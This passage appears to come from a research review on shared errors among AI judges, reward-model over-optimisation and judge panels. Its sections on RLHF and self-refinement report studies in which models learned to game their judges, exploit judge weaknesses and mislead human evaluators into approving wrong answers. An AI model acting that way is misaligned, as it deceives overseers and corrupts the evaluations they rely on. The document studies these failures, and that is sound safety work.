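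The formula's weakness is that it estimates a question's difficulty from the answers of the models under study. If every model has learned that the median is the middle element, they all fail the question about even-length lists. The formula then labels the question as hard, and the shared error disappears from the remainders. An outside measure of difficulty, such as how many people answer correctly, would not have this problem.

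In *The Subjectivity of Monoculture*, Jo, Garg and Raghavan (2026) returned to the two leaderboards used by Kim and colleagues, whose study Garg had also worked on, and added question difficulty to the analysis. Correlations between models shrank substantially, and some changed from strongly positive to slightly negative. Their analysis treats each answer option as a separate item, so it can also account for options that every model is prone to choose.

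They then showed how the adjustment can hide shared errors. When they analysed only OpenAI's models on HELM, the correlation between those models almost vanished, even though they probably have much in common. It grew as the researchers added models from other developers, because mistakes peculiar to a group can be identified only by comparing it with models outside the group. The same happened with 40 random forests, a simpler kind of model, that predicted people's incomes. They appeared independent when analysed alone, and their similarity became visible only when other kinds of model were added.

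Jo and colleagues also proved that a flexible enough account of difficulty can explain any pattern of right and wrong answers without assuming shared errors. A correlation near zero after adjusting for difficulty is therefore weak evidence that models are independent. On HELM, the researchers could not tell whether the models were independent or so alike that the method could not detect it. The evidence was clearer on the larger Hugging Face leaderboard, where models formed two groups that matched their origins (such as common contributors and model families) better than they matched skill in particular subjects. Jo and colleagues conclude that models on that leaderboard share some errors.

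Numerical estimates show the direction of an error as well as its presence. In *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models*, Fortuna and Bertalanič (2026) collected 2.5 million answers from 15 open models to questions that call for rough numerical estimates. The models tended to err in the same direction on the same questions. If the questions were merely hard, one model might guess far too high and another far too low. After the researchers corrected for a general tendency to overestimate small quantities and underestimate large ones, the correlation between two models' average errors was still 0.60 to 0.69.

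Pairs of models from the same family were not detectably more alike in this respect than other pairs. The cause is unclear, since misleading questions and mistakes in the answer key would also push every model the same way. The researchers flagged 5.5 per cent of the questions as possibly having wrong answers, and removing those questions made little difference. The models had at most 72 billion parameters and ran without extended reasoning, so stronger models may behave differently.

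Mixing models brought a modest benefit. Fortuna and Bertalanič calculated how many independent answers a group is worth:

effective number = N / (1 + (N − 1) · ρ)

where ρ is the correlation between the errors of two answers. For 30 answers from one model, ρ was 0.91 and the effective number was 1.1. With answers from different models, ρ was 0.59 and the number rose to 1.65. Averaging five models of similar accuracy cut the error by 6.6 per cent compared with averaging repeated answers from each of them separately. But none of the 4,928 mixtures that the researchers tried was significantly better than the best single model's own team.

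*Smart Alone, Blind Together* (2026) separates two causes of shared errors among copies of one model. Three copies each tried to infer what a teammate was thinking. With Claude models, all three copies were wrong together 4.7 to 18.6 times as often as they would have been if their errors were independent. Most of this excess arose because some teammates were hard to read. The rest was specific to the model and grew with its accuracy. The small Claude Haiku showed no such excess, while copies of Claude Opus 5.5 were all wrong together 1.66 times as often as difficulty alone would predict. Mixing different models removed the model-specific excess but not the effect of difficulty.

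The remedy for a shared failure depends on its cause. If the generator and the judge both fail because the problem is hard, another judge of the same ability will probably fail too, even if it comes from a different model family. Only a more capable judge or an outside check will help. If they fail because they learned the same false belief, a model that did not learn it can catch the error.

A developer's name is a poor guide to which models fail the same questions. Zinner grouped models by the questions they failed, and the groups hardly matched the companies that made them. On a scale where 0 is the match expected by chance and 1 is a perfect match, the groups scored 0.012 for the original data and −0.071 for ten models on 1,500 new questions. In the new data, small positive correlations between models from different families also remained after the adjustment for difficulty.

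Comparing what models write may work better. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) measures diversity using data compression, which can detect patterns that two texts share. Across 38 models and ten benchmarks, this measure was a better predictor of which models would fail together than their capabilities and the meaning of their answers alone. Groups chosen to be diverse by this measure agreed on a wrong answer less often than groups of equally capable models.

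### One outside review or two similar ones?

Song also had OpenAI's GPT-5.4 and two Google models, Gemini 2.5 Pro and the cheaper Gemini 2.5 Flash, review the work from the study of fresh sessions. That work consisted of 30 pieces by Claude Opus 4.6, with 150 planted errors in total.

A single review by a model from another family was not clearly better than one by Claude in a fresh session. When reviewers saw only the work, the F1 score was 32.1 per cent for GPT-5.4, 29.0 for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 27.0 for Gemini 2.5 Flash and 28.6 for Claude. None of the other models differed significantly from Claude, but with only 30 pieces of work, the test could have missed a moderate difference.

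The clearest result came from combining two reviews. All the reviewers in the table worked in fresh sessions and saw only the work.

| Two reviews | Planted errors found by at least one |
|---|---|
| Claude and Claude | 64 of 150 (42.7%) |
| Claude and GPT-5.4 | 85 of 150 (56.7%) |

The difference of 14 points is significant (p = 0.006), with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 7 to 22 points. But GPT-5.4 was also a stronger reviewer than Claude in this test. Its single review in the first run found 64 errors, as many as the two Claude reviews together. It is therefore fairer to compare the mixed pair with two GPT-5.4 reviews. On the 29 pieces of work where all the reviews succeeded, the mixed pair found 82 of 145 errors and the two GPT-5.4 reviews found 76, a difference of 4 points that is not significant (p = 0.18). Adding GPT-5.4 helped, but the experiment can't separate the effect of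 using a different model family from the effect of using a stronger reviewer.

The two models did find partly different errors. In the first run, Claude found 56 and GPT-5.4 found 64, and 35 of these were the same. If their findings had been independent, we would expect the pair to find

0.373 + 0.427 − 0.373 × 0.427 = 64 per cent

of the planted errors, or about 96. The actual total of 85 suggests that they tended to notice the same errors and miss the same ones. This could again come from difficulty, since some planted errors are easy for any reviewer to see.

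Across all runs, the average overlap was 46 per cent between Claude and GPT-5.4 and 37 per cent between Claude and Gemini 2.5 Flash, compared with 52 per cent between two Claude sessions. Part of the lower overlap may only reflect how many errors each model found. Flash found fewer than Claude, which limits how much their findings could overlap.

Reviewers also had different strengths. The next table gives F1 scores in per cent for reviewers that saw only the work.

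| Type of work | Claude | GPT-5.4 | Gemini 2.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Programs | 40.7 | 29.8 | 23.4 |
| Tutorials | 24.5 | 40.7 | 38.1 |
| Presentation scripts | 20.7 | 25.8 | 25.6 |

Claude was best at reviewing its own code, but the other models were better at reviewing its tutorials. GPT-5.4's score for code rose to 37.2 when it was also given the request, so some of Claude's advantage on code may have come from inferring what the program was meant to do. Song did not test these differences for significance, and there were only ten pieces of each type.

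An outside reviewer can also raise false alarms because of gaps in its own knowledge. Using a keyword search, Song attributed 187 of the 1,995 false alarms from outside reviewers to such gaps. In most of these, the reviewer claimed that a feature or tool mentioned in the work did not exist. A reviewer with older training data could reject correct code for using a recent version of a library.

The main comparison has other weaknesses. Claude's three runs varied widely, finding 56, 37 and 29 errors, and the reported pairs were among the best available. Over all the runs, mixed pairs found 45 to 57 per cent of the errors and Claude pairs found 30 to 43 per cent, so mixed pairs still found more. But Claude may have found more errors than it was credited with, because many of its reviews in the first run were in English and the matching program worked from Korean descriptions. A second test, on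 12 news articles, gave a similar result: GPT-5.4 found 77 per cent of the errors, Claude found 56 per cent, and together they found 86 per cent. The combined figure pools six reviews while each model's own figure pools three, so some of the increase would come from any extra reviews, even by the same model.

### Claude reviewing Claude

Anthropic's practice shows how much a company can rely on reviews by one family of models. In *How the Claude Code team does code review*, Wang (2026) and two Anthropic colleagues describe how the company checks changes to Claude Code, its programming agent. Claude writes about 90 per cent of the product's code. Before anyone proposes a change, Claude runs the tests and a second agent reviews the new code in a fresh context. Several agents then look for bugs in parallel, and others vote on each finding. A separate review covers security, and a classifier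 decides whether zero, one or two people must approve the change.

From June to September 2026, the number of accepted changes more than doubled, while the share that the team later had to reverse fell by more than 40 per cent. These figures show that the process can work at high volume, but they don't isolate the effect of the AI reviewers, because the team also uses automated tests, human approval and gradual release. The share of reversed changes also leaves out mistakes that nobody noticed.

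The tests add a kind of independence that more Claude reviewers would not. Osmani (2026), in *How the Claude Code team thinks about verification*, recommends running the finished product as a user would, and using software to try thousands of generated inputs. For example, a programmer might specify that a faster median function must always give the same result as a simple, trusted one, and let the software search for a list on which they differ. The search could find a bug with lists of even length even if no reviewer thought to check them. But Claude may be the one writing the test, and it could choose the wrong condition to check.

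A developer who writes under the name paddo objected that every AI reviewer in Anthropic's account is Claude, so they may all share any blind spot Claude has. *Claude Reviewing Claude* (paddo, 2026) examines five weeks of logs from a process that adds a review by OpenAI's Codex, Grok or Gemini. In 51 cases, the second model reviewed a change after Claude had, and it found at least one bug in 45 of them and a serious one in 29. One change would have counted a refund twice after a payment timed out, and Codex and Grok each found the error separately. Another would have let one user read another user's files.

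Claude checked all of the second models' findings and discarded about a quarter as wrong, so the count of real bugs also depends on Claude's judgement. paddo lists further problems: the Claude reviews ran at medium effort, some code changed between the two reviews, and one large change accounts for 12 of the 29 cases with serious bugs.

The log also has no control in which Claude reviewed the same changes a second time. In Song's *More Rounds, More Noise*, a second fresh review by Claude found more of the planted errors, so another Claude review might have caught some of paddo's bugs.

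Some of paddo's other tests suggest that repetition has limits. In one set, paddo had models redo past changes to a real project and then ran the original tests. On one change, Claude Opus failed the same two tests in all four attempts, while Gemini 4 Argon passed them every time. GPT-6 Sol overlooked one instruction in all four of its attempts, while Claude Sonnet followed it in all 80. On another change, no model from any developer passed.

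## What happens when the generator is trained to please the judge?

The reviewers in Song's and paddo's tests judged work by generators that had never been trained on their verdicts. When a verdict is used as a reward, training changes the generator in whatever way raises that reward, and a judge that did well on ordinary answers can begin to fail. Over-optimisation means training a generator against a judge, or selecting outputs by the judge's score, to the point where the score keeps rising while true quality stalls or falls. It is an example of Goodhart's law, the adage that a measure stops being a good measure when it becomes a target.

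Suppose a judge is reliable except that it gives far too high a score to one answer in 1,000, perhaps because of an impressive closing remark. Testing the judge on randomly chosen answers would barely reveal the flaw. In best-of-N sampling, the chance that at least one sample has the remark is 1 per cent with 10 samples, 10 per cent with 100 and 63 per cent with 1,000, and the judge picks that answer whenever it appears. Reinforcement learning rewards the remark each time it occurs, until most answers contain it. The generator can then start producing kinds of answer that were absent from the judge's training data.

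### Measuring the rise and fall

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured how far a developer can optimise against a reward model before quality drops. Using human judges would have taken too many labels, so they used InstructGPT's 6-billion-parameter reward model instead. This "gold" model scored 100,000 pairs of answers, and the higher-scoring answer in each pair was labelled as preferred. They trained smaller "proxy" reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on 90,000 of these labels. They then optimised policies against the proxies, using either best-of-N sampling or PPO, and scored the resulting answers with the gold model as well.

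The proxy's score kept rising, while the gold score rose and then fell. To describe the curve, Gao and colleagues used d, the square root of the KL divergence between the optimised policy and the starting model. They found that the gold reward R follows

best-of-N: R(d) = d(α − βd)

reinforcement learning: R(d) = d(α − β log d)

Here R is 0 for the starting model, α sets how fast quality improves at first, and β sets how fast the proxy's errors eat into the improvement. For best-of-N, the KL divergence follows directly from the number of samples:

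KL = log N − (N − 1) / N

The best-of-N curve peaks where its slope, α − 2βd, is zero, which is at d = α / (2β). If α = 1 and β = 0.25, for example, the peak is at d = 2, which corresponds to a KL divergence of 4 and about 147 samples.

| Samples (N) | KL | d | Gold reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 10 | 1.4 | 1.18 | 0.83 |
| 147 | 4.0 | 2.00 | 1.00 |
| 1,000 | 5.9 | 2.43 | 0.95 |
| 60,000 | 10.0 | 3.16 | 0.66 |

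Increasing the number of samples from 10 to 147 raises the gold reward by 0.17, and increasing it further to 60,000 lowers the reward by twice that amount. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-N formula using data for up to 1,000 samples, and it correctly predicted the results for up to 60,000.

The reinforcement learning curve peaks where log d = α/β − 1. With α = 1 and β = 0.4, the peak is at d = 4.5, or a KL divergence of about 20. Best-of-N would need more than a billion samples to reach that divergence. In the experiments, reinforcement learning needed much more KL than best-of-N for the same improvement, so the same divergence doesn't mean the same amount of optimisation under both methods.

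Larger proxies withstood more optimisation, and β fell smoothly as they grew. More comparison labels also helped, although proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 were hardly better than chance. The larger policy gained less from optimising against the proxy because it started out better, but its gold score peaked at almost the same KL divergence as the smaller one's. The researchers compared only two policy sizes, 1.2 and 6 billion parameters, so the results are weak evidence about much stronger generators.

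### Why quality falls instead of levelling off

Random noise in the judge's scores would not make quality fall. Suppose each score is the answer's true quality plus independent noise, both normally distributed. Choosing high scores then selects partly for quality and partly for luck:

expected gain in quality = gain in score × Var(quality) / (Var(quality) + Var(noise))

If the noise in the judge's scores has a third of the variance of the answers' quality, an answer that scores 2 points above average is, on average, 1.5 points better than average. Answers with higher scores are still better on average, but by less than the scores suggest.

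Gao and colleagues therefore attribute the fall mainly to answers unlike those in the reward model's training data. If longer answers were always better in that data, the reward model may keep rewarding length well past the point where it helps. It may also reward a by-product of quality as if it were a cause. Informative answers, for example, tend to be long, but padding a short answer doesn't make it more informative. The researchers thought their models were too weak to actively manipulate a judge, and warned that the formulas might not hold for models that could.

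### Later tests of the formulas

In *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023) reproduced the rise and fall with open models. They saw it again when they reversed a quarter of the labels to imitate disagreement among people.

Over-optimisation also occurs without a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) applied the reinforcement learning formula to methods such as DPO, using GPT-4's verdicts in place of a gold score. The formula fitted well, with half the error of a quadratic in the KL divergence. But a quadratic in d, the form of the best-of-N formula, fitted about as well, so these results do not favour the logarithm. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey, describes the same pattern across training methods and model sizes, and notes that over-optimisation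 can begin before the first pass through the training data ends.

Gao and colleagues found no clean formula for the effect of the number of labels. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, propose one:

best attainable gain ∝ √min(log M, K)

where M is the number of comparisons and K is the KL divergence that the developer allows. Beyond roughly log M, further optimisation brings no benefit and risks over-optimisation. Ten times as many comparisons justify only about 2.3 more units of KL. Going from 1,000 comparisons to a million would double log M and so raise the attainable gain by about 41 per cent.

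Aouad and colleagues tested this with a gold model of 70 billion parameters and proxies trained on 600 to 300,000 comparisons. For the smallest proxy, the formula explained 99.2 per cent of the variation in peak gold reward, while linear growth in M explained 57.1 per cent. Log M without the square root explained 99.0 per cent, so the experiments support slow growth more firmly than the square root itself. They used best-of-N and a reweighting of samples that approximates reinforcement learning, but did not train a policy or use human labels.

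### When the misled judge is a person

These experiments treat a gold model's labels as perfect, so they leave out the mistakes made by the people who normally supply labels. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested whether ordinary RLHF would also make models better at convincing people of wrong answers.

The models either answered a two-option question about a passage of about 5,000 tokens and argued for their answer, or wrote a program to solve a difficult problem. Both tasks had reliable ways to check whether an answer was right. The researchers used PPO to train models with 7 billion parameters. For the reading task, they used two reward models, one trained on people's verdicts on similar arguments and the other on general chatbot preferences. They then paid 35 experienced readers and 10 programming students to judge answers from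 before and after training, with bonuses for correct judgments. Evaluators had 3 minutes for each reading question and 10 minutes for each program.

The models' accuracy hardly changed, but approval rose in all three cases. Evaluators' false positive rate also rose by 18 to 24 points.

| Task and reward | Rise in approval | Evaluators' error rate | Evaluators' false positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
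| Reading, task-specific reward | 6.0 points | 42.9% to 58.5% | 41.0% to 65.1% |
| Reading, general reward | 9.4 points | 40.8% to 48.2% | 46.7% to 70.2% |
| Programming | 14.3 points | 31.3% to 45.7% | 29.6% to 47.9% |

In the first row, evaluators ended up wrong more than half the time. The false positive rates cover only questions that the model got wrong both before and after training, so they show that its wrong answers became more convincing. After training, its arguments for wrong answers were more consistent, and its faulty programs were harder to read.

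Between 71 and 90 per cent of evaluators made more errors after the model was trained, depending on the task and reward. They didn't put in less effort. Readers used the full three minutes in both cases, and programmers spent slightly longer on the trained model's work. When Wen and colleagues instead rewarded the models for actual correctness, accuracy improved and wrong answers misled people far less often, which suggests that the flawed reward was the cause.

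The programming result depends partly on a stand-in for human judgement. There were too few human verdicts to train a reward model, so the reward was 1 if a program passed the two easiest tests and 0 otherwise. This reward agreed with evaluators' verdicts nearly as well as the evaluators agreed with each other (correlations of 0.59 and 0.63). People with an hour for each question would presumably catch more errors than the time-limited evaluators did, but many of the people who supply preference labels also work quickly.

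### Over-optimisation without training

*Spontaneous Reward Hacking in Iterative Self-Refinement* (Pan, He and colleagues, 2024) found a similar gap between a judge's scores and people's without changing any model's weights. The same model, GPT-3.5 or GPT-4, judged and revised 23 college application essays. As the judge, it gave each essay scores from 1 to 10 and written feedback, and as the author, it revised the essay. After five rounds, people with a background in the humanities graded every version using the same rubric, without knowing the version's history.

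With GPT-3.5, the judge and the people gave the original essays similar scores. Over the following rounds, the judge's scores rose well above the people's, which fell in the last round. The exception was grammar and punctuation, where both sets of scores kept improving. A second copy of GPT-3.5, which saw one essay at a time, gave scores close to the people's throughout. This suggests the model could grade these essays reasonably well but became too generous during the exchange.

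Pan and colleagues varied whether the judge and the author each saw one or three earlier rounds of their exchange. When both saw the same rounds, the judge's scores diverged from human scores, and more so with three rounds than with one. When they saw different numbers of rounds, the gap was not statistically significant. Context length can't explain this, because a pair that saw one and three rounds had more context in total than a pair that saw one each. The researchers suggest that a model with the same context in both roles misreads the rubric in the same way, so the author makes changes that the judge wrongly approves.

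The inflation was milder with GPT-4, and people's scores for its later essays rose. With only 23 original essays, the experiment could have missed a modest gap in the settings with different contexts. Still, the result suggests that an easy precaution is to have the judge score the final draft in a new session, then compare that score with the one from the loop.

### Reasoning judges as a source of reward

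A judge that reasons before scoring might be harder to exploit. *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026), a study from Yale and Meta, compared such judges with ones that output only a score. The gold judge, the open model gpt-oss-120b, scored answers from 0 to 9. Qwen3 models learned to imitate its scores, and some also learned from its written reasoning. The researchers then trained three small models, including Llama 3.1 8B, on the Qwen judges' scores.

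Every policy trained with a non-reasoning judge over-optimised. Most eventually got the maximum score of 9 from their training judge, while the gold judge's score fell sharply. Increasing the training judge's size from 1.7 to 14 billion parameters made the gold judge's score peak higher and fall later, but did not prevent the fall. Giving the 14-billion-parameter judge a rubric written by the gold judge for each request didn't prevent it either.

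Policies trained with the 4- and 8-billion-parameter reasoning judges did not show this fall. Their gold scores rose slowly for 700 to 1,000 training steps and then climbed quickly. An ordinary test of the judges would not have predicted this, because the 14-billion-parameter non-reasoning judge agreed with the gold judge slightly more than the 4-billion-parameter reasoning judge did (87.8 versus 85.9, where 100 is perfect agreement).

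But when Liu and colleagues examined 100 examples of the Llama model's output, they found that it had learned to get high gold scores by consistently exploiting weaknesses in the judges instead of doing what users asked. Adding a warning about such answers to the gold judge's instructions did not solve the problem. The same model won about 90 per cent of comparisons on the creative writing part of Arena-Hard, a chatbot test, with GPT-4.1 as the judge. That placed it above Gemini 2.5, a much stronger model.

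The reasoning judges avoided the usual fall in the gold judge's score only if they had learned from the gold judge's reasoning. Judges that learned to reason through reinforcement learning alone led to over-optimisation, and a judge that imitated only very brief reasoning did too, to a lesser degree. One likely explanation is that close imitation copied the gold judge's weaknesses as well as its standards, so both judges overrated the same outputs. If so, the experiment also shows a limit of using gold models to study over-optimisation, because a small gap between the two scores can mean either that the trained judge is accurate or that both judges make the same mistake.

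### Limiting how far the policy moves

In Gao and colleagues' experiments, the KL penalty in the RLHF objective worked much like stopping training early. The policy settled closer to its starting point, but at any given distance from that point, the gold reward was no higher than without the penalty. They caution that this result may depend on their training settings. Liu and colleagues tried four penalty weights from 0.001 to 0.1 with their largest non-reasoning judge, and the policy over-optimised with all of them. Coste and colleagues prevented over-optimisation with a single reward model by using a weight of 0.2, but the policy then improved much less.

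*Failure Modes of Maximum Entropy RLHF* (2025) is more favourable to the KL penalty. It compares KL-constrained training with a method that encourages varied output but does not tie the policy to a reference model. KL-constrained training remained stable at a higher learning rate, while the other method was fragile. Under that method, a model with 2.8 billion parameters over-optimised severely at KL values that models with 1 and 6.9 billion parameters tolerated, so a KL value that is safe for one model may not be safe for another.

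These results are compatible. The penalty helps if the judge's errors are on outputs that the starting model rarely produces, but it does not correct those errors, and if its weight is small enough, the policy will still learn to produce those outputs.

Early stopping needs a signal that training does not optimise. In the best-of-N example, the best stopping point is 147 samples, but the proxy's score keeps rising after that. A developer can have people or a separate judge score the model's outputs at intervals and keep the version they rate highest. This works only if the new evaluators don't share the first judge's weaknesses. It would have failed with Wen and colleagues' evaluators, who would have preferred the trained models, and with GPT-4.1, which would have rated Liu and colleagues' Llama model highly.

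### Fresh labels

Developers can also collect new comparisons on the policy's latest answers and retrain the reward model, so that answers which were unfamiliar to the old reward model are familiar to the new one. If they split a distance d into k equal rounds, Gao and colleagues' formula becomes

R(d) = d(α − β log d + β log k)

With α = 1, β = 0.4 and d = 4.5, four rounds would raise the gold reward from 1.8 to about 4.3. This assumes that α and β stay the same in every round and that the distances add up. The extra term doesn't change α, so fresh labels don't reduce the part of the error that comes from noise.

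In *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025) ran four rounds of RLHF with small Pythia models and a 7-billion-parameter gold reward model. In the first round, the gold score dropped below zero once the KL divergence passed about 200. By the fourth round, it stayed positive even at high KL. Most of the improvement came in the first three rounds, and none of the methods they tried eliminated over-optimisation entirely.

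Keeping the comparisons from every round worked better than using only the latest ones or a fixed-size sample. Restarting the policy from the supervised model each round also helped. A policy that continued from the previous round's weights often failed to recover once it had over-optimised, even with a better reward model, partly because its answers had become less varied. Because of the restarts, distances did not add up across rounds, so the experiment doesn't directly test Gao and colleagues' formula.

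All of these rounds used labels from a gold model, which were correct by definition. If the trained policy has become better at convincing labellers, as in Wen and colleagues' experiment, each new batch of labels may contain more of the mistakes the reward model is supposed to unlearn.

### Ensembles and their shared errors

An ensemble scores each answer with several reward models, in the hope that a policy can't fool all of them at once. Coste and colleagues trained five copies of a reward model that differed only in their random seeds. They compared the plain average with two more cautious rules:

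worst case = lowest of the five scores

variance-penalised = average − λ · variance

Suppose the five models give a flawed answer scores of 1.0, 1.1, 0.9, 1.0 and 3.0, and all five give a sound answer 1.3. The flawed answer has the higher average, 1.4, so the plain average selects it. Its lowest score is 0.9, and its variance-penalised score with λ = 0.5 is 1.08. Both are below 1.3, so both cautious rules select the sound answer.

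In best-of-N sampling with up to 12,500 answers, neither cautious rule led to over-optimisation, even with a quarter of the labels wrong. With those noisy labels, ensembles improved the final gold score by up to about 75 per cent compared with a single reward model. In reinforcement learning, the cautious rules reduced over-optimisation but eliminated it only when Coste and colleagues added a small KL penalty. A weight of 0.01 was enough, a twentieth of what a single reward model needed, and it barely reduced performance.

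In *Helping or Herding?* (2023), Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues at Google used human preference data and found that reward models with nearly equal test scores made different errors, and that a policy trained on one of them learned to score well with that model in particular. They pretrained five language models of each size from scratch, varying only the random seed, and fine-tuned each one five times as a reward model. The 25 reward models of each size were almost equally accurate on ordinary comparisons. But when they chose the best of 16 answers, two models with different pretraining picked different answers more than half the time. Their disagreements grew during reinforcement learning, especially with a weak KL penalty.

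Ensembles built from different pretraining runs therefore worked better than ensembles that shared one, and both worked better than a single reward model. But some errors appeared in every member, so ensembles did not prevent them. Policies trained for helpfulness overused a formulaic style of answer, those trained to summarise well wrote summaries that were too long, and those trained for factual accuracy wrote summaries that were too short.

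Averaging five models cuts the standard deviation of their independent errors to 1/√5 of its original size, but leaves any shared error unchanged. *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) proves more generally that as an ensemble grows, the policy trained on it approaches the best policy for the members' average score. Any bias in that average therefore carries over to the policy.

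The cautious rules have the same weakness, because they detect errors only when the reward models disagree. If the labellers overlooked lists of even length, all five reward models may give the faulty median function a high score. The lowest score is then high and the variance is close to zero, so neither rule detects the error. Eisenstein and colleagues' models all learned from the same pretraining text and preference labels. Reward models from different families might share fewer errors, but Kim and colleagues' results suggest that they would still share many.

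## What makes a judge more reliable?

Eisenstein and colleagues' reward models all scored the same formulaic style too highly, so averaging their scores could not remove that error. Developers who use prompted judges often similarly have several models vote, usually from different companies, and hope that the majority will be right when any one judge is wrong.

### How many votes is a panel worth?

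Fortuna and Bertalanič's formula for how many independent answers a group is worth also applies to a panel of judges. If there are k judges, and the errors of any two have a correlation of φ, then

effective votes = k / (1 + (k − 1) · φ)

The formula comes from comparing variances. If each judge's errors have variance v, the average of k judges has variance v(1 + (k − 1)φ) / k, and the average of n independent judges has variance v / n. The number of effective votes is the n that makes these two variances equal. Nine judges count as nine votes if their errors are unrelated and as one vote if their errors are identical.

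Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, applied it to nine models from seven families, including GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. In the main test, each model read 1,000 pairs of sentences from a dataset called MNLI and decided whether the first sentence implied the second, contradicted it or did neither. A hundred people had already labelled every pair, and Kohli counted the majority's label as correct. The average correlation between two models' errors was 0.391, so the panel was worth

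9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391) = 2.18 votes

The figure for people was 5.79, based on ten labels per pair drawn at random from the hundred, so it is not exactly comparable with the models' figure. With nine labels the formula gives about 5.5, which is still more than twice as high.

Kohli repeated the test on two similar datasets and on RewardBench, where the judges choose the better of two answers. The table gives accuracies in per cent. The last column is an estimate of how accurate the majority vote would be if the same nine judges erred independently.

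| Dataset | Effective votes | Panel | Best single judge | Nine independent judges |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNLI | 2.18 | 72.0 | 71.8 | 94.0 |
| SNLI | 2.35 | 77.7 | 84.2 | 91.7 |
| AlphaNLI | 2.48 | 88.7 | 91.2 | 96.3 |
| RewardBench | 1.99 | 92.7 | 95.5 | 99.5 |

The panel beat its best member only on MNLI, by 0.2 points, which is within the noise. Unanimity was also weaker evidence than it looks. All nine judges agreed on 319 of the MNLI pairs and were wrong on 9 per cent of them, whereas independent judges would have been wrong on 0.02 per cent. Agreement was still informative, because the panel was right only 63 per cent of the time when at least one judge dissented.

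Some sentence pairs are hard, which would make any group of judges fail together. Kohli controlled for this by sorting the pairs into three groups by how much the hundred people had disagreed. This measure does not depend on the models, so it avoids the flaw in Zinner's adjustment, which can mistake an error common to all models for a difficult question. When Kohli shuffled each judge's errors within the groups, the average correlation between judges' errors fell from 0.391 to 0.06. Difficulty explained 7 per cent of the panel's 22-point shortfall on MNLI, or 13.5 per cent with ten groups instead of three.

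Human disagreement is not a perfect measure either. A pair may be hard for models but easy for people, and the method then counts the models' difficulty as a shared error. Models may also have a defensible reading of some sentences that differs from most people's. But whatever the cause, the extra votes add little for anyone who wants to know how people would label the sentences.

Choosing judges from different families did not help much. Errors correlated at about 0.44 within a family and 0.39 across families. The highest correlation, 0.60, was between Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, which come from different families. These results fit Kim and colleagues' finding that accurate models share errors even when their developers differ. Asking the judges to reason in writing raised the average correlation to 0.456.

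However many judges are added, the formula can never exceed 1 / φ, or about 2.6 votes here. Li, Yu and Li (2026), in *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?*, tested 32 judges on the same three kinds of sentence task and found 1.97 to 2.23 effective votes. They also show that the result depends on what the panel is used for. For estimating how people's opinions divide, such as 60 per cent for one label and 40 for another, the 32 judges did as well as 2.3 to 3.8 randomly chosen people. A measure of how varied the judges' errors were gave 4.2 to 6.5. This last figure is the highest but the least useful on its own, because a panel can err in many different ways and still have an average far from the human one.

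Better ways of counting votes recovered little of the lost accuracy. Kohli tried weighting the judges by accuracy and also tried a standard method that estimates each judge's error rates from the votes alone. Neither closed more than 11 per cent of the gap between the panel and nine independent judges. Choosing the members more carefully brought a small gain. Li and colleagues started with the five or seven most accurate judges and replaced at most two of them with models that ranked 15th to 32nd. Accuracy rose by 0.1 to 1.1 points, because the strong models they removed had mostly duplicated the others' errors. They used human labels to find these swaps, so a developer would need human labels too.

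### Why panels can still be worth using

These results seem to contradict *Replacing Judges with Juries* (Verga, Hofstätter and colleagues, 2024), which argued for panels. On six datasets, its panel of smaller models from different families outperformed a single large judge. The panel also showed less bias towards its members' own output and cost less than a seventh as much.

The difference lies mainly in what each panel is compared with. Kohli compares the panel with its best member, and says Verga and colleagues compare theirs with the average judge. Averaging cancels the quirks of individual models, so a panel can easily beat its average member. Kohli's own panel did so on MNLI, where its members were right 67.5 per cent of the time on average, 4.5 points less than the panel. A developer without labelled examples doesn't know which judge is best, so a panel protects against choosing a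 poor one. With labelled examples, the developer can find the best judge and may not need the others.

Peer review of scientific papers tests judges on longer and more open-ended work. Wei, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Second Opinions or Echoes?*, had up to eight models from different families review 1,404 submissions to six machine learning conferences. Individually, the models' scores agreed with human reviewers' scores as well as other humans' scores did. But all eight together were worth only 2.4 to 3.0 human reviewers, and their scoring errors were two to four times as correlated as humans' errors. Their pooled reviews missed 33 to 47 per cent of the weaknesses that human reviewers raised.

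Discussion did not correct the shared errors, and the models' scores moved together as they read the authors' replies and one another's reviews. Wei and colleagues tried six remedies, including diversifying the models, pointing out missed weaknesses and discouraging conformity. None both restored independent judgement and improved the panel's scores.

The reviews also influenced later decisions. According to Newsroom America's *When eight AI reviewers agree on the wrong answer* (2026), nine models acted as the official who accepts or rejects a paper. All nine disagreed with the conference's decision on 11.2 per cent of submissions when they read AI reviews, and on 5.8 per cent when they read human ones. Some difference is expected because the conferences based their decisions on those same human reviews. The study measures agreement with people, not whether a paper is sound, and models get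 no credit in its main count of missed weaknesses for problems that only they noticed.

A single AI review can still be very good. King and Worthington (2026), in *AI Article Reviews Dominate Human Peer Reviews at Their Best*, compared AI reviews with well-paid experts' reviews that editors and authors had considered unusually good. The AI reviews were better on every measure the researchers could construct. This is compatible with Wei and colleagues' results, since eight excellent reviews that make the same points are worth little more than one. *Position: Stop Automating Peer Review Without Rigorous Evaluation* (2026) also found excessive agreement among AI reviewers of papers for the ICLR conference. It found that having a language model rewrite a paper could significantly raise the scores that AI reviewers gave it, a problem that a larger panel may not solve.

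### Training a critic to find errors

Developers can also train a single judge to find more errors, as OpenAI did with CriticGPT, described in *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*. Contractors inserted bugs into code that ChatGPT had written and described each bug as a reviewer would. This gave the researchers a known error in each piece of code, and they used RLHF to train CriticGPT to write critiques that found such errors.

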